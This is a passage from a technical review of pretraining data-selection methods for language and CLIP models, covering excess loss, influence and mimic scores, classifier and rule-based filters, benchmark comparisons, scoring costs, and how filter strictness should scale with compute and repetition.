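A model trained on selected data may later become the reference for another model. Whether the bias compounds depends partly on which pool the next filter uses. Suppose 10% of a pool is on one subject, and a filter keeps 20% of those samples but 30% of the rest. The subject's share falls to 6.9%. Running an equally biased filter on what remains lowers it to 4.7%, but running it on a similar fresh pool gives 6.9% again. With fresh pools, the loss gets worse only if the new reference has a stronger bias than the old one.

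Some evidence suggests that this can happen, though it doesn't come from web filters. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) found that a model judging pairs of responses can pass its own preference to the model trained on its judgements, in some cases more strongly after a second round. Kim and colleagues' results were mixed. In two of the models, students passed the owl preference to a second generation through captions they wrote. When students instead selected images for the next generation, the effect did not meet the criterion in two models, and the other two failed the checks needed to judge it.

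Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, studied a related loop mathematically. In their model, people choose the outputs they like, the next model trains on those choices, and people's tastes shift toward what they see. If the model trains only on these choices, whatever has an early advantage eventually takes over. Adding enough outside data prevents this and leads to the same outcome from any starting point. Web filtering is closer to the case with outside data as long as each generation of models draws on a new crawl of mostly human-written pages, though crawls already include some pages that models wrote or edited.

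## How do loss gaps and validation-set gradients compare with it?

The mimic score takes its direction from a reference model's weights, while excess loss needs only the reference model's predictions. Influence scores use a small set of examples of what the new model should do well, instead of a finished reference model. To a first approximation, all three are versions of the same calculation, which helps explain when the mimic score should work.

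### Excess loss

A sample's excess loss is its loss under the model in training minus its loss under the reference model:

$$e_t(x) = \ell(x;\theta_t) - \ell(x;\theta_{\text{ref}}).$$

Subtracting the reference model's loss separates hard but learnable samples from those that are just hard. Suppose the model in training has a loss of 4 on both a page of random characters and a chemistry lesson. A good reference model might have a loss of 3.9 on the random characters and 2.5 on the lesson, so their excess losses are 0.1 and 1.5. A page that both models already predict well also scores near zero.

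Rho-Loss, from 2022, uses this score during training. At each step it draws more samples than it needs and trains on the ones with the highest excess loss. Its reference model learns from held-out data of the same kind as the pool, then stays fixed. Rho-1, from 2024, applies the same idea to individual tokens, so a model can learn from only part of a document.

Brandfonbrener, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CoLoR-Filter*, replaced the model in training with a second fixed model. They first train a small language model on ordinary web text (the prior model), then fine-tune a copy of it on examples of the target task. A sample's score is the amount by which fine-tuning lowered its loss:

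$$c(x) = \ell(x;\theta_{\text{prior}}) - \ell(x;\theta_{\text{prior+target}}).$$

Neither term in CoLoR-Filter's score depends on the model being trained, so a developer can score the whole pool in advance, on many machines at once, and reuse the scores for later models. Rho-Loss has to compute one of its two terms during the run. But CoLoR-Filter's scores can't adapt as the new model learns.

In the main test, the pool was C4 and the target set was 7.4 million tokens of questions and correct answers from the training sets of eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Two 150-million-weight models chose the data for a model with 1.2 billion weights.

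| Training data | Tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 25 billion | 53.1% |
| Best 1 in 7 | 25 billion | 56.5% |
| Best 1 in 16 | 10 billion | 57.6% |
| Best 1 in 32 | 5 billion | 55.8% |
| Best 1 in 64 | 2.5 billion | 54.6% |

The strictest filter beat random selection with a tenth of the tokens. When the filter kept 1 sample in 16, the large model needed about 3 billion tokens to match the random baseline. Scoring the pool takes a good deal of computation, but the total compute was still about 2.7 times lower.

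The subtraction was essential. In a smaller experiment, where every selected set had 3.1 billion tokens, random data gave an average accuracy of 46.3% and CoLoR-Filter gave 49.1%. Choosing the samples with the lowest loss under the fine-tuned model alone gave 46.0%. A version of Rho-Loss adapted to the same target scored 46.1% when its reference model was trained only on the small target set, and 48.5% when the reference was also trained on general web text. Much of the difference between Rho-Loss and CoLoR-Filter therefore came from the quality of the reference model.

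### Influence scores

An influence score estimates how training on a sample would change the loss on a target set, usually called the validation set. Let L_V be the average loss on that set and g_x the gradient of sample x. One small training step on x changes the target loss by about

$$L_V(\theta) - L_V(\theta-\eta g_x) \;\approx\; \eta\,\langle \nabla L_V(\theta),\, g_x\rangle.$$

The score is positive if the sample and the target set push the weights in similar directions. TracIn, from 2020, adds up these products over several checkpoints of a training run:

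$$\text{TracIn}(x)=\sum_k \eta_k\,\langle \nabla L_V(\theta_k),\, g_x(\theta_k)\rangle.$$

LESS, from 2024, adapts this to instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning a language model on instructions paired with good responses. It replaces the sample's plain gradient with Γ, the update that the Adam optimiser would make, and the dot product with a cosine:

$$\text{LESS}(x)=\sum_k \eta_k\,\cos\!\big(\nabla L_V(\theta_k),\, \Gamma_x(\theta_k)\big).$$

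The cosine removes the effect of gradient magnitude, which varies with the length of the answer. LESS then keeps the top 5% of the pool.

GREATS and MATES, both from 2024, repeat the scoring as the model learns. GREATS draws twice as many samples as it needs at each step, computes η⟨∇L_V, g_x⟩ for each sample and trains on the higher-scoring half. MATES measures the left-hand side of the first formula directly by taking a trial step on each of a limited number of documents and recording the change in target loss. It then trains a small language model to predict that change for the rest of the pool.

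| Method | Reference model | Target examples | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimic score | One with the same architecture | None | A separate gradient for each sample |
| Rho-Loss | One of any architecture | None, but the reference needs held-out data | Forward passes through two models for each candidate |
| CoLoR-Filter | Two small models | Yes | Two forward passes for each candidate, all in advance |
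| TracIn and LESS | None, but they use saved checkpoints | Yes | A gradient for each sample at each checkpoint |
| GREATS | None | Yes | A forward and backward pass for each candidate |
| MATES | None, but it trains a small predictor | Yes | Trial steps, then a pass of the predictor over the pool |

### How the three scores are related

For a small change in the weights, the change in a sample's loss is roughly its gradient multiplied by the change. If g is the sample's gradient at the current weights and v is the target vector, then

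$$\ell(x;\theta_{\text{ref}}) \approx \ell(x;\theta_t)+\langle g,v\rangle, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \langle -g,v\rangle \approx \ell(x;\theta_t)-\ell(x;\theta_{\text{ref}}).$$

The right-hand side is the excess loss. The left-hand side is the mimic score multiplied by the length of v, which is the same for every sample at a given step. The two scores therefore rank the samples in the same order when the approximation is good enough.

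In a simple example, the model has a single weight θ and each sample's loss is ½(θ − a)², where a is the weight that minimizes that loss. The current weight is 0 and the reference weight is 1.

| Best weight, a | ⟨−g, v⟩ | Loss at 0 | Loss at 1 | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.5 | 2 | −1.5 |

The approximation is too high by 0.5 each time, so the ranking is still correct.

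Influence scores fit the same formula. Take the current model, give it one small training step on the target set, and use the result as the reference model. The target vector is then v = −η∇L_V, and

$$\langle -g_x, v\rangle = \eta\,\langle g_x,\nabla L_V\rangle,$$

which is the influence score. An influence score is therefore a mimic score toward a reference only one step away, and both approximate an excess loss. When Huang and colleagues compared Grad-Mimic with gradients from a validation set, they were comparing two choices of direction.

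*Train on Validation (ToV)* (Jain, Sasoglu and Montanari, 2026) uses this relationship to avoid computing separate gradients. The product is symmetric, so the effect of a pool sample on the target loss is about the same as the effect of the target set on that sample's loss. Suppose the weight is 0, the learning rate is 0.1, the target example has a = 2 and the pool sample has a = 3. A step on the pool sample lowers the target example's loss by 0.555, and a step on the target example lowers the pool sample's loss by 0.58. The formula gives 0.6 for both. ToV measures the loss of every pool sample, trains briefly on the target set, and measures the losses again. This takes two forward passes over the pool, repeated at several points in training.

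### Where the approximation fails

The next term in the expansion depends on the sample's curvature, or how quickly its gradient changes as the weights move. With H_x for the matrix of second derivatives,

$$\ell(x;\theta_t)-\ell(x;\theta_{\text{ref}}) \approx \langle -g,v\rangle - \tfrac12\, v^{\top}H_x v.$$

In the table above, every sample has the same curvature, so the correction is 0.5 for all of them. Suppose we add a sample with ten times the curvature, whose loss is 5(θ − 0.4)². Its product with the target vector is 4, the highest of the four. But its loss rises from 0.8 at the current weight to 1.8 at the reference weight, so its excess loss is −1. The mimic score ranks this sample first even though the reference model predicts it worse than the new model does.

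The problem gets worse with distance, because the product grows in proportion to the distance while the correction grows with its square. If the reference weight were 0.1 instead of 1, the new sample would have a product of 0.4 and an excess loss of 0.35. The sample with a = 3 would have 0.3 and 0.295, so both scores would rank the new sample first. Jain and colleagues likewise keep their approximation accurate by using a tenth of the normal learning rate on the target set.

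A mimic score toward a public CLIP model has no such protection, because the new model starts from random weights, far from the reference. Reordering the reference's hidden units can also turn a positive mimic score negative, but the excess loss stays the same because the model's outputs don't change. For two CLIP models trained separately, the first-order argument therefore gives little reason to treat the mimic score as a substitute for excess loss.

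Using a single layer adds another error. If g and v cover only the last layer, their product approximates the effect of putting the reference's last layer on top of the new model's other layers. That hybrid could be much worse than either model. This problem doesn't arise in the main label-noise experiments, where the two models share every other layer, which may partly explain why Grad-Mimic and Rho-Loss performed so similarly there.

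Anyone who has the reference model's weights can also run the model and compute excess loss. A useful test would be to filter a DataComp pool by excess loss, using the same reference model and keeping the same number of pairs as the mimic-score filter. If excess loss did better, there would be little reason to compute a separate gradient for each pair.

### What newer methods have achieved

Most recent work tries to compute influence scores with less compute or to estimate effects beyond one training step. *BLISS* (Hao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small scoring model to weight samples. A second small model learns from the weighted samples, and the scoring model adjusts the weights to reduce the second model's loss on a target set. *DAiSy* (Fan and Jaggi, 2026) computes exact influence scores only for documents that the main model is already training on. A linear model learns to predict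 these scores from each document's embedding (a vector that represents its meaning), then chooses the next documents.

*GRASP* (Min, Chen and Li, 2026) scores whole sets of samples to account for redundancy. The table gives the main pretraining results. The tests differ between papers, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Method | Model weights | Training tokens | Accuracy, random data | Accuracy, selected data |
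|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLISS | 410 million | 25 billion | 44.5% | 45.9% |
| BLISS | 1 billion | 25 billion | 46.4% | 47.9% |
| GRASP (one science test) | 1 billion | 25 billion | 32.0% | 34.0% |
| DAiSy, benchmark target | 124 million | 33.6 billion | 43.2% | 48.5% |
| DAiSy, benchmark target | 720 million | 33.6 billion | 49.0% | 54.1% |
| DAiSy, educational web target | 720 million | 33.6 billion | 49.0% | 53.1% |

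DAiSy's gains are the largest, but a much simpler method achieves much of the same improvement. Fan and Jaggi also ranked documents by how close their embeddings were to the target set's average embedding, without using gradients. This raised the 720-million-weight model's score to 51.8% with the benchmark target, a little over half of DAiSy's improvement. With a looser filter that kept a quarter of the candidates, it achieved about three quarters of the improvement.

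Selecting for a target also made the model worse at other things. The same DAiSy run that gained 5.1 points on average lost 5.3 on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage and wasn't part of the benchmark target. Stricter selection also raised the loss on ordinary web text.

The case for BLISS over MATES is weaker. With 25 billion tokens, BLISS led by 0.2 points in the smaller model and 0.4 in the larger one. Hao and colleagues then compared the two methods in a model with 2.8 billion weights, trained on 15 billion tokens, and BLISS finished 1.4 points ahead, at 49.0%. But the BLISS and MATES models differed by 0.7 points after the first round, when both had trained on random data, so some of the final lead could easily be luck.

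The two papers' results also seem to conflict on whether MATES is worth using. In the BLISS experiments, MATES beat random selection by 1.1 points in the 1-billion-weight model and added 13% to the computation. Fan and Jaggi compared the methods after equal computing time, and MATES had a higher loss than uniform sampling (3.573 against 3.519). But their model had only 124 million weights, and tuning the predictor took 17.9 of MATES's 28.8 GPU-hours. That tuning time matters much less when the main model is large.

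To fine-tune Llama 3 8B, Jain and colleagues selected 8,192 examples from a pool of about 37,000, using 1,024 target examples. They repeated each of five set-ups ten times. Their method gave a lower test loss than random selection in all five and did better than LESS in four. In an earlier version of the paper, Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025) found that LESS didn't improve on random selection on a different task, recognising people's names in text.

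In these experiments, half of the selected examples came from the top of the ranking, and the researchers chose the rest at random. They did this partly because the scores estimate the value of adding one example to a random set, not to a set made up entirely of high scorers. Mixing in random examples helped in three of the five set-ups, and using only the top scorers was generally better in the other two.

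GRASP addresses the same problem by subtracting a penalty for redundancy. If u_i is the update from sample i and g_V is the gradient on the target set, the benefit of a set S is at least

$$\eta\sum_{i\in S}\langle g_V,u_i\rangle-\frac{\beta\eta^2}{2}\Big\lVert\sum_{i\in S}u_i\Big\rVert^2,$$

where β limits how sharply the target loss can curve. The first term adds up influence scores, and the second grows quickly when many updates point the same way. In the earlier example with a target vector of (4, 4), two sports stories had a higher total score than one sports story and one business story, by 40 to 32. If we subtract half the squared length of the combined push, the totals become 6 and 16, and the mixed pair wins.

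To test the idea, Min and colleagues trained many models with 50 million weights on different subsets of a pool of 10 billion tokens, then checked how well each method predicted the ranking of the results. GRASP had an average rank correlation of 0.36 across five benchmarks, compared with 0.17 for TracIn. (GRASP uses cheap approximations in place of the exact updates.)

On one science benchmark, when each subset contained 20% of the pool, adding up GRASP's individual scores gave a correlation of −0.29, so subsets with higher totals tended to produce worse models. Including the redundancy terms raised the correlation to 0.52. When each subset contained 99% of the pool, the redundancy terms made no difference. Redundancy therefore matters most for strict filters, which also save the most training. The test used very small models, so the exact correlations may not apply to larger ones.

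### When the target looks like the pool

All the large gains above came from target sets that differed from the pool. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also tried selecting data from C4 to reduce the loss on C4 itself. CoLoR-Filter was no better than random selection. Rho-Loss helped slightly, but not nearly enough to justify its computation, and choosing samples with a low loss under the reference alone did worse than random selection.

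The CoLoR-Filter part of this test was fairly weak. Its two models were checkpoints from the same run, taken after 2.5 billion and 3.1 billion tokens, so the difference between their losses may have been mostly noise.

But Fan and Jaggi found much the same with a different method. They gave DAiSy a target set of 976 ordinary web documents spread evenly over 16 topics. The 124-million-weight models scored between 42.7% and 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for uniform sampling. With a target set of 721 highly rated educational pages, the models scored between 45.0% and 46.5%.

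Much of the benefit therefore comes from moving the training data toward what the developer wants. C4 and FineWeb had also already been through hand-written filters, so they contained less junk than a raw crawl. On a noisier pool, selection might help even with a very general target.

With the mimic score, the developer chooses this target by choosing a reference model, and so decides what the new model should be good at without ever writing down a target task. A reference trained on well-matched image-caption pairs gives a different direction from the average direction of a raw crawl. One trained on a random sample of the same crawl might help with little beyond spotting obvious noise.

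### What gradient similarity responds to

Samples that teach similar skills often share a format as well, so their gradients may be similar because of the format rather than the skill. For example, many tests of factual knowledge use multiple-choice questions, so a method that matches the format would appear to match the knowledge.

Kim, Jung and colleagues separated task from answer format in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (September 2026). They took five benchmarks covering trivia, reading, arithmetic, science and computer code, and wrote the questions from each in seven answer formats. Two formats asked for a judgement such as true or false, four asked for one of four options (with labels such as A–D or 1–4), and one asked for structured text in JSON. The resulting 35 data sets let the researchers change the task while keeping the format, or the reverse.

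They compared 64 examples from each data set by the cosine similarity of their gradients. Gradients vary more within some sets than within others, so they divided the average similarity between two sets by the geometric mean of the average similarities within each. For example, if the average similarity is 0.25 within one set, 0.16 within the other and 0.08 between the two, the corrected value is 0.08/0.2 = 0.4.

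The corrected similarity was near 0.4 between different benchmarks with the same class of answer format, but near 0 between versions of the same benchmark in different classes, about the same as between sets with nothing in common. So a trivia question and an arithmetic problem that are both answered with a letter have more similar gradients than two versions of the same trivia question, one answered with a letter and the other with true or false. The pattern held in eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion weights, and from early pretraining onward.

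A likely reason is that the loss covers only the answer. If the answer is the single letter B, the whole gradient comes from predicting that letter, and much of it may train the model to answer with a letter rather than to pick the right one.

The effect also appears in data that LESS selected. Kim and colleagues examined the published selections for three benchmarks, each containing the top 5% of a pool of 270,000 examples. In the selection for MMLU, a multiple-choice test, examples with letter answers were 3.7 times as common as in the pool. Step-by-step answers were 2.4 times as common in the selection for a reasoning benchmark, and short answers were 1.9 times as common in the selection for a question-answering benchmark.

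The selections can still be useful. The researchers point out that data in the right format often raises benchmark scores, because a model that answers in the wrong form can lose marks for things it knows. Their results cast more doubt on the explanation for LESS's success than on the success itself. But a developer who wants a model to reason better may instead get one that is better at writing answers in a particular style.

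Small changes in the target set's wording also affect the selection. In *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, Gu, Pang and Shen (2026) wrote five versions of each target set that differed only in the wording of their instructions, then used each version to select 5% of a training pool. They measured agreement by dividing the number of examples two selections shared by the number that appeared in either. For HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, LESS's selections with Llama 2 7B had an agreement of only 22.6%. At that level, two selections of equal size share about 37% of their examples.

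Their remedy, published in October, is to compare gradients from a single layer, chosen because its updates are large but change little when the wording changes. They then combine the gradient ranking with a ranking by similarity of meaning that a separate text-embedding model produces.

| Model | LESS, average agreement | TracIn, average agreement | New method, average agreement | New method's accuracy gain over random data |
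|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2% | 49.1% | 58.3% | 2.1 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 40.0% | 35.7% | 48.7% | 1.0 points |

Most of the improvement in agreement came from the choice of layer. Using that layer without the ranking by meaning gave 56.4% and 47.0% agreement. The new method had the highest average accuracy in both models, but its lead over LESS and TracIn in Qwen3 wasn't statistically significant. It was also less consistent than LESS on one of the five benchmarks in that model. A selection can also be stable under rewording and still favour one answer format, the problem that Kim and colleagues measured.

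It always chose layers near the middle, between 12 and 16 of 32 in Llama 2 and between 18 and 23 of 36 in Qwen3. Huang and colleagues didn't include the middle layers or measure stability when they compared layers for Grad-Mimic, so we don't know whether a middle layer would give more stable mimic scores.

This evidence about format and wording all comes from experiments that fine-tuned language models, and none of them used the mimic score. Pretraining on web text counts the loss on every token instead of only those in a short answer, so the effect could be weaker there. CLIP has no answer format, but its captions vary in length and style. Very short and very long captions get low mimic scores, which could mean that the score depends on form or that those captions make poor training data. Researchers could test this by writing several captions with the same meaning for each image and checking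 how much the mimic score changes.

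## Which kinds of filter give better models, and does scale change the answer?

Most developers of large language models filter web text with hand-written rules and then rank the remaining documents with a small classifier. They rarely use gradients or loss gaps. In published tests, other methods have rarely beaten this combination of rules and a classifier. It is less clear how much text a filter should keep, because the best amount depends on the size of the model and the length of the training run.

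### Rules and perplexity filters

Rules take little compute because they mostly involve counting. Gopher, a language model that DeepMind described in 2021, popularised many of the rules still in use. Its rules keep documents of 50 to 100,000 words and drop those with more than one hash sign or ellipsis for every ten words. A repetition rule splits a document into lines, paragraphs or short runs of words and measures how many are duplicates. If the limit is 30%, a shop page with "Add to basket" on 40 of its 100 lines fails. Another rule requires at least two occurrences of common English words such as "the" and "of", which removes keyword lists and many pages in other languages.

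Language identification needs a trained model, but a very small one. *CCNet* (2019), a system for extracting text from Common Crawl, used the fastText classifier, which averages vectors for small pieces of a text and applies a linear formula to the average. For each page, fastText outputs the most probable language and a confidence score.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) measured how much of a random sample of Common Crawl passes each kind of filter. RefinedWeb is a public data set whose rules many later projects copied.

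| Filter applied to the raw sample | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| English only | 28.2% |
| Repetition limits | 45.3% |
| At least two common English words | 50.4% |
| All of RefinedWeb's rules | 13% |
| Rules, removal of duplicates and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

If the first three filters worked independently, together they would leave about 6% of the text. The full set includes these three and several others but leaves 13%, so the filters must often remove the same pages.

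A perplexity filter scores a document by how well a language model predicts it. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among four options.

*CCNet* trained small language models on Wikipedia in 48 languages and used them to calculate the perplexity of each paragraph in the crawl. It then split each language's text into equal thirds, called head, middle and tail, with the text most like Wikipedia in the head. Filtering this way removes a lot of garbled text, but a poem or a chat between friends can also have a high perplexity because it doesn't read like an encyclopedia.

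### The DataComp and DCLM comparisons

In 2023, Gadre and colleagues tested CLIP-score thresholds on DataComp's pool of 1.28 billion image-text pairs. The model trained without a filter had an average score of 0.437 over 38 tasks.

| Share kept, by CLIP score (ViT-L/14) | Average over 38 tasks |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.486 |
| 20% | 0.521 |
| 30% | 0.529 |
| 40% | 0.529 |
| 50% | 0.528 |

Any share from 30% to 50% worked about equally well. On the pool ten times larger, Gadre and colleagues got 0.650 from the top 30%, compared with 0.621 from the whole pool. The same filter's gain was 0.029, down from 0.092 on the smaller pool. Repetition can't explain the drop, because training used each selected pair about three times at both sizes. The gain may have shrunk partly because a strong model has less room to improve, but the model was also larger, and later work on text suggests that larger models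 need less filtering.

A year later, *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the equivalent benchmark for text, known as DCLM. Its full pool contains 240 trillion tokens. The main score, CORE, averages 22 tests, scaled so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. The table shows results for models with 1.4 billion weights trained on 28.8 billion tokens.

| Filter added to RefinedWeb's rules | CORE |
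|---|---|
| None | 27.5 |
| Pages that other pages are likely to link to (PageRank) | 26.1 |
| Removing documents with similar meanings | 27.1 |
| Linear classifier on text embeddings | 27.2 |
| Asking a language model whether the document is useful | 28.6 |
| Low perplexity | 29.0 |
| Average of the model's top predictions | 29.2 |
| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

The simplest classifier performed best, and three of the other methods did worse than using the rules alone. The differences are small enough that chance could have changed the order of some closely ranked methods, and Li and colleagues say they could not study variation between runs properly. But the result counts against the idea that judging a document well requires a model that can understand it.

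The examples used to train the classifier mattered at least as much as the method. Models with 7 billion weights scored 41.0 on CORE when the examples of good text were instructions with answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. They scored 35.7 when the examples came from Wikipedia, below the 36.9 for the RefinedWeb data set. The choice of examples also affects which kinds of text the classifier favors.

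Stricter filtering also helped. Keeping the top 10% gave 41.0, compared with 39.8 for the top 15% and 38.7 for the top 20%. Li and colleagues then combined their filtered web text with mathematics and code and trained a 7-billion-weight model on 2.6 trillion tokens. It scored 64% on the MMLU benchmark, compared with 66% for Llama 3 8B, whose training used 6.6 times as much compute.

Scale hardly changed the ranking of data sets in DCLM's experiments. Across ten data sets, scores from 1.4-billion-parameter models had a correlation of 0.956 with scores from 7-billion-parameter models. But scale could still matter when a strict filter leaves so little text that training has to repeat it, and these experiments barely tested that. The pool for the 7-billion-parameter models had 7.85 trillion tokens, and training used only 138 billion, so even a filter that kept under 2% of the pool left roughly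 enough text to train with almost no repetition.

### Choosing text that resembles a test

DCLM's researchers found good examples by trying several sets and checking the benchmark results. Mizrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, made the benchmarks the explicit target. Their method, BETR, has three steps:

1. Convert the benchmarks' training questions and 10 million web documents into embeddings.
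2. Let each question rank the documents by similarity, and score each document by the best rank it gets from any question.
3. Train a fastText classifier to recognise the top 10% of these documents, then run it over the whole pool.

They trained more than 500 models and reported the results as compute multipliers. A multiplier of 2 means a model needs half as much compute to reach the same score. On text that had passed RefinedWeb's rules, BETR had a multiplier of 1.8 over DCLM's classifier and 4.7 over no further filtering. On Nemotron-CC, another large web collection, the multipliers were 2.5 and 4.7.

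These gains depend heavily on the choice of test. The models in the table have 7 billion weights and were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens from the RefinedWeb-style pool. "Core" here is a set of ten common benchmarks, different from DCLM's CORE score, and the other set contains 39 benchmarks.

| Filter | Core benchmarks | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM's classifier | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| BETR, aimed at the Core benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |
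| BETR, aimed at the other benchmarks | 65.0 | 46.4 |

Targeting the Core benchmarks raised the score on them by 1.7 points but lowered the score on the rest by 2.1. The fairest test of general quality is the bottom-left result, where BETR was evaluated on benchmarks it had not used to select data. It beat DCLM's classifier by only 0.2 points there, and by 0.7 on Nemotron-CC. So BETR is very good at raising scores on the benchmarks developers target, but at best slightly better than DCLM's filter at finding generally useful text.

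Language-model classifiers with 302 million weights predicted BETR's document rankings more accurately than fastText did (82.4% against 75.4%), but training on the documents they selected produced slightly worse models. Mizrahi and colleagues say they can't explain this.

*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (April 2026) compares documents by the neurons they activate in an existing language model. For each document, the method lists the most active 0.3% of neurons in every layer, then checks how often the same neurons appear on the target examples' lists. If a layer's three most active neurons for a document are on the lists of 80%, 50% and 10% of the target examples, the document's score for that layer is (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.47. The document's final score is the average over layers.

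The tests used models with 1.2 billion weights. Each method chose 30 billion tokens from a pool of 150 billion.

| Method | One model for each benchmark | One model for all six |
|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 44.9% |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | – | 47.4% |
| BETR | 48.8% | 44.4% |
| Neuron activations (Qwen3 1.7B) | 49.8% | 48.5% |

FineWeb-Edu is a selection of web pages that a classifier rated as educational. The paper emphasises a 2.4-point lead over this classifier, but that figure compares six specialised models with one general model. The general models differ by 1.1 points. BETR scored below random selection, which is strange because Mizrahi and colleagues found that it worked well with several targets. The newer paper split the budget equally between benchmarks and merged the selections without removing duplicates, which may have disadvantaged BETR.

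### Recent practice and the cost of scoring

Recent open models still mostly filter data with rules and then with classifiers. Olmo 3 and the Arabic model in *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) both do this. Nemotron-CC combines several classifiers and adds text that a language model has rephrased. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) adapts the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers to other languages and keeps the top 10% of documents. Even a version trained only on English examples did significantly better than no model-based filter.

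*MiniCPM4* (2025), the report on a family of small open models, describes a fastText filter for FineWeb. Models with 1.2 billion weights, trained on about 100 billion tokens, scored an average of 45.9 with the filtered text, against 44.6 with FineWeb-Edu and 42.3 with FineWeb itself. The team chose fastText largely because it takes less compute. It estimated that scoring 15 trillion tokens would take about 6,000 GPU-hours with a classifier based on a language model, and less than 1,000 hours with fastText on one server with 80 ordinary processors.

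We can estimate the other costs from the usual rules of thumb. A forward pass takes about two operations per weight for each token, and a forward and backward pass together take about six. In DCLM's larger runs, an H100 graphics processor did about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. Scoring 15 trillion tokens would then cost roughly:

| Score | Operations | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, 150-million-weight model | 4.5 × 10²¹ | 3,000 |
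| Loss gap between two such models | 9 × 10²¹ | 6,000 |
| Full gradient, one such model | 1.4 × 10²² | 9,000 or more |
| Neuron activations, 1.7-billion-weight model | 5.1 × 10²² | 34,000 |
| Full gradient, 1-billion-weight model | 9 × 10²² | 60,000 or more |
| *For comparison: training MiniCPM4 8B on 8.3 trillion tokens* | 4 × 10²³ | 270,000 |

The gradient figures leave out the extra computation needed to keep each sample's gradient separate, which made Grad-Mimic's batches about 22 times slower in Huang and colleagues' test. A score from the last layer alone could take much less computation, because the backward pass can stop there. But Grad-Mimic collects its scores during a training run, and scoring 15 trillion tokens this way with an 8-billion-weight model would take almost twice the compute of MiniCPM4's main training run. Scoring the pool with a small model would be more practical,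 if the scores still worked for a large one.

A score that takes a lot of compute can still save more compute in training than it uses, as CoLoR-Filter did in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' experiments. Developers can also run the less demanding filters first, so that the most demanding one only has to process the remaining data. But the extra compute is only worthwhile if the score leads to a better model, and nobody appears to have published a head-to-head test of gradient scores against a good quality classifier with a model of 7 billion weights or more.

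The closest tests are much smaller. *OPUS* (2026) compared a gradient-based method with the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers, using GPT-2 Large and XL (at most 1.5 billion weights) and 30 billion training tokens. It found that gradient-based scores work better when they account for how the optimiser rescales gradients, which the mimic score ignores. Fan and Jaggi also trained models on FineWeb-Edu as a baseline for DAiSy, the largest with 720 million weights.

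### Why longer runs need looser filters

Suppose a developer has a pool of 1 trillion tokens and enough compute to train on 1 trillion. A filter that keeps 10% leaves 100 billion tokens, so the model trains on each of them ten times. It learns less from later passes because it has already learned much of what the text contains. If the run were only 100 billion tokens long, the same filter would cause no repetition.

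A common way to model the loss of value is to convert repeated text into an equivalent amount of new text. In the version that Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, take from earlier work, D unique tokens seen r times are worth

$$D_{\text{eff}} = D\left[1 + r_1\left(1 - e^{-(r-1)/r_1}\right)\right],$$

where r₁ sets how quickly the value fades. However long training continues, the effective amount can't exceed D(1 + r₁), a ceiling that *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also discusses. With r₁ = 15, the example works out as follows.

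| Share of pool kept | 1-trillion-token run: passes | Effective tokens | 4-trillion-token run: passes | Effective tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.78 trillion | 40 | 1.49 trillion |
| 40% | 2.5 | 0.97 trillion | 10 | 3.11 trillion |
| 100% | 1 | 1 trillion | 4 | 3.72 trillion |

In the shorter run, keeping only the best 10% of the text reduces the effective data by about a fifth, and the better quality could easily make up for that. In the longer run, it reduces the effective data by more than half, so the best text would have to be far better than the rest to compensate.

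Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, were the first to state this trade-off clearly, for CLIP models. They used DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs and varied training length from 32 million to 640 million samples. At 128 million samples, training on the roughly 10% of pairs kept by a CLIP-score filter beat training on the unfiltered pool by 7.5 points, averaged over 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million samples, the unfiltered pool gave better results. By then, the model trained on filtered data had seen each pair around 35 times.

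The best threshold also changed with training length. In the shortest runs, keeping the top 10–20% worked best and keeping 40% worked worst, but at 640 million samples the order reversed. A benchmark with one fixed training length can't show this. Huang and colleagues' comparison of the mimic score, the rules and the CLIP score has the same limitation, so a longer run could change the ranking or favour a different retention rate.

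Model size also matters when no text repeats. Mizrahi and colleagues had enough text for a single pass at every retention rate, and still found that larger training budgets favoured looser filters. Keeping the top 3% was best at 10²⁰ operations, 10% at around 10²², and 30% at 10²³. They fitted the formula

$$F = 4\times 10^{-5}\, C^{0.25},$$

where F is the percentage of tokens to keep and C is the number of operations. Ten times the compute therefore calls for keeping about 1.8 times as much text. When they kept the model size fixed and only trained for longer, the change was much more gradual, which suggests that larger models are better at learning from varied, noisy text.

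The researchers fitted the formula to four retention rates (3%, 10%, 30% and 100%), using models with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations, so the 30% figure is already an extrapolation. Taken literally, the formula implies that filtering should stop at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, more than a thousand times beyond the fitted range. The researchers warn that the relationship may change as the percentage of data kept approaches 100.

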